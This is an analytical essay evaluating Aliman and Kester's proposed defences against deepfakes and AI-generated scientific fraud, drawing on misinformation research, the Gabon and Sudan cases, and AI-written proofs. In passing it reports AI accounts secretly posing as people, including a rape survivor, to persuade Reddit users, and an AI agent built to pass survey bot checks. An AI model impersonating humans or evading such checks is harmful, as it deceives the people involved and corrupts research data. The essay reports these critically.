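Researchers disagree about whether existing training helps people tell true information from false or only makes them more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of games that teach players the tricks behind misinformation, and found that players became more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that several common interventions, tested in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. But in 2025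 Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 experiments on "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation, and found that it helped people tell true from false without making them more suspicious in general. Several young adults interviewed for *Does the Story Matter?* (2025), a study of a misinformation game, already expressed "deep skepticism of everything" they saw online.

The favourable results may not carry over to VR. Inoculation teaches people to spot recurring tricks, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. Aliman and Kester want fakes based on plausible alternatives to real events, and a well-made one may contain none of these tricks. Practice cannot teach people to tell such a fake from a true report if nothing in the scene distinguishes the two.

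Trainees could learn to take the headset off and check elsewhere. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) taught American high-school students to leave an unfamiliar website and look up who was behind it. After six lessons, the students judged online sources better than a comparison group did. A VR version of this training seems worth trying, though little of it would need to take place in VR.

The training could also lead people to remember its fakes as real. In the experiment by Rubo and colleagues, participants confused sources even though they knew they would have to name them. Errors were most common, at about 26%, between the headset and the monitor, the two artificial sources. A real report and a fake one seen in the same headset would resemble each other even more, so a trainee might remember the fake massacre but forget that it was an exercise.

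### Simulating harm, and reminders of death

In the third defence, people would experience the consequences of doubt and false memory in VR, which Aliman and Kester hope would make them more vigilant. Their example is Gabon, where suspicion that a video was a deepfake preceded a failed coup. But the danger there came from doubt, so simulating it ought to teach people not to call things fake too readily, while simulating false memory would teach them to be less trusting. Someone who went through both might become better calibrated or merely anxious, and only testing them on both true and fake items would show which.

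Aliman and Kester suggest strengthening the lesson with *mortality salience*, the awareness of one's own death. They cite a study by Chittaro and colleagues, *Mortality salience in virtual reality experiences and its effects on users' attitudes towards risk* (2017), as evidence that VR can produce this awareness and encourage safer attitudes towards risk. These attitudes are very different from the ability to recognise a forged report.

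The wider research on mortality salience is also in doubt. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the author of a pro-American essay to a critic of the country. *Many Labs 4*, a multi-laboratory project with more than 1,500 participants, failed to reproduce this result, with or without advice from the original researchers. This weakens the evidence for the theory the proposal draws on, though it does not refute Chittaro and colleagues, who measured something else.

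If the classic effect is real, the proposal has a worse problem, because people who think about death cling more tightly to the worldview they already have. A government supporter who had just been reminded of death would then be even less willing to believe a true report of soldiers firing on a crowd.

### Bots that reward criticism

The fourth defence would use confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes, to counteract that same bias. Aliman and Kester imagine social media spaces, and later VR ones, where bots draw attention to criticism and continued learning. Members would get used to criticising, as they now get used to agreeing. Aliman and Kester call this defence incomplete but principled, and it is the only one of the four that could keep working long after someone has seen a fake.

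The most relevant evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A single chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true.

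This is good news for a follower of Popper, because specific criticism changed minds that many people had thought closed. Aliman and Kester, however, propose "AI-aided social peer pressure", and people under pressure may learn to sound critical without examining anything. Persuasive chatbots can also spread falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods which made the bots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Whoever runs the bots would therefore strongly influence what members of the space came to doubt.

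Aliman and Kester do not say whether the bots would identify themselves. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed why this matters when they secretly placed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant personal histories, including a rape survivor. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users objected that they had been manipulated without consent, and the researchers decided not to publish. A defence against deception can hardly depend on bots that pose as people, and it may not need to, since Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbot arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

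## The authors' later work and the record of events

The VR training that Aliman and Kester proposed in 2020 grew out of their earlier work on machine ethics. In 2019 they published two papers, one with Peter Werkhoven, that presented VR as a testbed where people could experience the results of an ethical choice before anyone built it into a machine. In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* they applied the same idea to defending against forgers. They recommended that defenders use *design fictions*, which are stories or prototypes of a possible future, to work out what an attacker might do.

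With Yampolskiy, Aliman and Kester then applied this kind of imagination to the past. For each recorded AI incident, they tried to think, within a time limit, of a plausible way it could have gone worse. They rated harm from 1, for almost none, to 5, for a threat to humanity's existence, and kept only incidents whose worse version rated at least 4, meaning that people could have died. They kept faked pornography because a victim might kill herself or a mob might attack her, but excluded fraud with cloned voices.

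They chose this threshold only as an illustration, but using it can cause the method to miss major incidents. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes a fraud that Hong Kong police reported in early 2024. An employee joined a video meeting with deepfakes of senior colleagues and then transferred about $25 million. Nobody died, so a search for lethal outcomes would have missed one of the most expensive deepfake frauds on record.

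### Doubts about genuine recordings

One entry on the list is *automated disconcertion*, the authors' term for confusion about what is real that arises merely because deepfakes exist. People may dismiss a genuine recording, accept a fake one, or be unable to decide in a reasonable time. Aliman and colleagues call the confusion automated because, once it has begun, it continues without anyone's effort.

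Their main example is Gabon. President Ali Bongo suffered a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad for treatment. His government at first spoke only of fatigue, and rumours spread that he had died. On 31 December it released a video of his New Year address. He looked stiff and blinked little, and some Gabonese called the video a deepfake. A week later a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising. Loyal forces defeated them within hours.

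Aliman and colleagues write that the coup was "partially grounded" in the mistaken belief that the video was a deepfake. The article they rely on, Karen Hao's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019), supports part of this. Hao reported that the soldiers cited the video as part of their motivation, and that forensic analysis never found anything altered in it. But Reuters reported at the time that their leader said the address reinforced doubts about the president's ability to do his job. A genuine video of a sick president would support that complaint better than a fake one. The soldiers also blamed the authorities for deaths after the disputed election of 2016. So the video probably helped to prompt the coup, but there is little evidence that the soldiers acted because they thought it was a deepfake.

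The evidence from Sudan is better, because a researcher there counted what people wrote. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* compares replies to two posts on X during the civil war. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Fact-checkers at Beam Reports, a Sudanese organisation, found that it was AI-generated. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol had dismissed a genuine and embarrassing recording of himself as AI-generated. The table gives the results for about 100 of the most-liked comments on each post.

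| | Gould's post (fake recording, shared as real) | Ardol's post (real recording, called fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that distrusted the post | 82% | 91% |
| Comments that trusted it | 9% | 2% |
| Share of the reasons for distrust that concerned AI | 10% | 35% |

Most commenters correctly rejected both Gould's fake recording and Ardol's false excuse. But their reasons for rejecting Gould's recording had little to do with the recording itself. The most common reason, at 37%, was distrust of Gould. In another 16% of the reasons, the commenter accepted the recording as real and objected only to Gould's interpretation of it. Ardol's critics examined the evidence more closely. Several argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, insider jokes and local slang, which was reasonable in 2023 but would be a poor argument now.

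The same habits worked less well when the truth was unwelcome. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47% doubted or disbelieved the video. Someone also made a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians and openly said it was AI-generated, but others shared it as authentic and national television broadcast it.

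These figures are rough because people who comment on political posts are more partisan than people who only read them, and because the researcher had to infer each commenter's beliefs. Even so, the Sudanese cases suggest that "automated" is the wrong word. Ardol had a reputation to protect, and the army's supporters wanted Hemedti dead. Some of those supporters explained the videos by a twin or a humanoid robot, so they would have had an excuse even without deepfakes. The existence of deepfakes gave people a new reason to reject what they already wanted to reject, and that may be harder to correct than confusion that spreads by itself.

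Such doubts endanger *epistemic security*, a term Aliman and Kester later adopted for the protection of a society's processes of reasoning and creating knowledge. The term does not appear in the 2020 article, but the concern there that forgery will slow down refutation is a concern about epistemic security. Ferrara wants researchers to measure epistemic security, and describes the growing burden of establishing what happened as an "epistemic tax". The Sudan case shows how hard the measuring will be, since a survey that scored only whether people reached the right answer would have rated the commenters on Gould's post highly.

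### From fake worlds to fake science

Aliman and Kester shifted their focus from news to science in *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* (2021), which introduced the "SEA AI attack", the deliberate use of AI-generated material to mislead scientists or engineers. They called such attacks feasible but "not yet prevalent", and repeated this in the book chapter *Immoral programming* (2022), where they discussed fake data, papers and peer reviews.

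Aliman and Kester's evidence came from language models that now look primitive. Other researchers had trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write false reports of cyberattacks, and security experts accepted most of them as true. In a small study, peer reviews written by GPT-2 had misled experienced reviewers. Aliman and Kester also gave GPT-2 two sentences from their own abstract. Its output described experiments that nobody had conducted and cited an article called "Deepfaking Theses at the University of Cambridge" in a physics journal.

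They imagined two ways to use such material. An attacker could flood a field with contradictory papers so that the public concludes that scientists can't agree on anything. An attacker could also flood it with papers that agree. If dozens of fake studies falsely reported that some method protected computers from intrusion, engineers might install it and become less vigilant.

AI-generated material has since become common in all three forms:

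- **Papers.** Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became fashionable after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.
- **Reviews.** *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had screened about 75,800 reviews for a leading AI conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The software classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the submitted papers.
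- **Data.** Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

None of this shows that SEA AI attacks are common, because an attack requires malice. Most of the biomedical authors were probably polishing their English, most of the reviewers were probably short of time, and Westwood built the agent as a warning. But a careless review can get a good paper rejected as easily as a malicious one can, and Aliman and Kester feared that a growing share of AI-generated reviews could skew the direction of research. Their definition of the threat covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out the non-malicious use that came first. A deliberate attacker would also now be hard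 to distinguish from other people using AI.

### Three defences of science

Aliman and Kester propose three defences, all of which draw on Popper and Deutsch. They recommend that scientists judge explanations before data, judge content apart from its source, and attack their own best theories. They expect these measures to make science resilient to attack but not immune.

If journals judged explanations first, every experimental paper would have to explain why its result matters to a wider theory, and scientists would discard experiments designed only to confirm one. Aliman and Kester also favour *registered reports*, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study from its plan, before anyone has collected the data. This removes the common temptation to chase an exciting result in order to get published. It does little to stop a forger, who can submit an excellent plan, win acceptance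 and then make up the data.

Judging content apart from its source is the boldest of the three. Aliman and Kester point out that a machine's output may be true or useful by accident, just as a liar may be mistaken and say something true. They would therefore stop trying to detect AI-written papers and instead have human readers, with help from language models, screen out submissions that explain nothing, whoever or whatever wrote them. Honest authors whose style resembles a machine's would then no longer come under suspicion.

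Scientists would attack their own theories by stating them boldly enough that a single test could refute them, and then looking for that test. Aliman and Kester extend this to journals. Researchers would deliberately submit AI-written papers to see which ones got through, and tell the editors afterwards, much as security testers break into a company's network with its permission. This seems the most practical of their proposals, because it would measure how often fakes get past reviewers and doesn't depend on any theory of what AI can do.

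### Where the source can be ignored

Mathematics is a good test of the second defence. *Retraction Watch* (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that OpenAI had posted the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. An unreleased AI model wrote them, and they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check.

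Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author writes every step as code, and a small program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. The reader still has to check that the formal statement at the top means what the author claims in English, because a correct proof of a different statement doesn't support the claim. Apart from that, it makes no difference whether the proof came from a Fields medallist, a fraudster or a machine, so Aliman and Kester's advice works as they hoped for these manuscripts.

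The other 55% had no such code, so readers had to follow the argument themselves or trust someone who had. According to *Retraction Watch*, the three that OpenAI withdrew had a sign error. Mathematicians can at least find such an error on the page, even if checking takes weeks.

A reported measurement is different, because the page contains only the claim that someone measured something. In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted a paper about more than a thousand scientists at a large materials company. It reported that those with access to an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. According to the paper, the tool took over much of the work of thinking up candidates, so the best scientists gained most because they could tell which suggestions were worth testing. Prominent economists praised the work. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or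 validity of the data".

MIT did not say that anyone had used AI to produce the data, but the case shows what a SEA AI attack could exploit. A reader who put explanation before data would have been impressed, and one who ignored the source would have had no reason to ask the key question of whether the company had ever run the experiment. Other scientists could not repeat the study because only the company could have supplied the records.

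Aliman and Kester conceded in 2020 that scientists depend on one another's honesty. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) start from the same dependence in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*. They describe public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust, which people can exploit for money or reputation. On this view, a reader who ignores the source still depends on the chain but no longer inspects it.

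So the defence works to the extent that readers can repeat the check themselves. Anyone with a laptop can rerun a Lean proof, and a chemist can repeat a cheap reaction within a week, but few people can repeat a ten-year medical trial, and nobody can repeat a past event such as a shooting.

### A game about discovery

Aliman and Kester returned to VR in *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022), which proposes that people use VR to practise against deepfakes and takes fake text as its example. A later paper, *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, describes a training game in more detail, though nobody seems to have built it. The paper draws on the psychology of stage magic, which studies how a performer can steer an audience's attention, memory and reasoning.

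On the game's first level, the player meets characters in VR and has to say which are people and which are AIs. The level is based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a woman from a machine that is pretending to be one. The AI characters use a magician's methods. They might distract the player with a joke at the crucial moment, or retell an earlier event so that she remembers it wrongly. Aliman and Kester accept that the player may be unable to tell the people from the AIs.

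The second level has two virtual rooms with three participants each. In one, a human scientist works live with two AI assistants. In the other, all three are AIs, and the one in the scientist's place may have been trained on everything the scientist has written. The player has to find the room with the human. Aliman and Kester think that present-day AI can imitate anything except discovery, and that the scientist can therefore enable the player to identify the room by coming up with something new that had seemed impossible.

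Even in 2023 this would have been a hard game to win, because few scientists can make a discovery on demand while a stranger watches. The larger difficulty is the claim about AI, on which the defences of science also depend. In *Immoral programming*, Aliman and Kester divide everything into two types. Type II entities can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and humans are the only known examples. Type I covers everything else, including dogs, stone tools and language models. They say that Type I AI cannot mimic explanatory knowledge, so scientists can protect science by insisting on explanations.

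### Proofs and explanations

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine the products formed by every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The *determinant* subtracts half of these products, and the resulting cancellations allow a fast method of calculation. The *permanent* adds all of them, and nobody had found a fast method for it. The new proofs, both with Lean versions, establish that none exists for ordinary numbers, because the additions and multiplications required grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

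On one reading, this refutes Aliman and Kester's claim about AI. The models had no existing proof to imitate, and specialists had failed for decades to find one. A good proof also explains why a statement has to be true. Aliman and Kester could hardly reply that mathematics has nothing to do with explanation, because Deutsch argued in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that mathematicians seek explanation, not certainty.

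On the other reading, a proof is not yet an explanation in Deutsch's sense. The theory that the Earth's axis is tilted explains the seasons by describing what causes them, whereas a proof may show only that a statement follows from the axioms. Lean can confirm thousands of steps without giving anyone an idea of why the theorem holds. If human mathematicians later find the idea in the proof, one could say that they created the explanation and the machine supplied the raw material. These proofs are also no evidence about whether an AI could find a new physical theory, which would require guessing at causes that no axiom contains.

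The second reading can save the claim. Aliman and Kester's definition requires an entity to create explanations *consciously*, and no proof or theory, however original, could demonstrate that its author was conscious. But if the claim depends on that word, nothing an AI produces could ever count as evidence against it. In their third defence, Aliman and Kester themselves advise scientists to avoid that kind of safe formulation.

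It would not fix the practical advice either. Reviewers can judge only a paper's text. If they reject papers that explain nothing, they will stop the sort of text that GPT-2 produced but let through an AI-written paper whose argument is as good as a mathematician's. Aliman and Kester would rightly welcome that result for an honest paper, but a persuasive explanation in a dishonest one would no longer show that a person had thought the matter through. The game has the same problem, because a player who heard a proof of VP ≠ VNP from one of the two rooms would have followed the rule she had been taught and picked that room as the human one.
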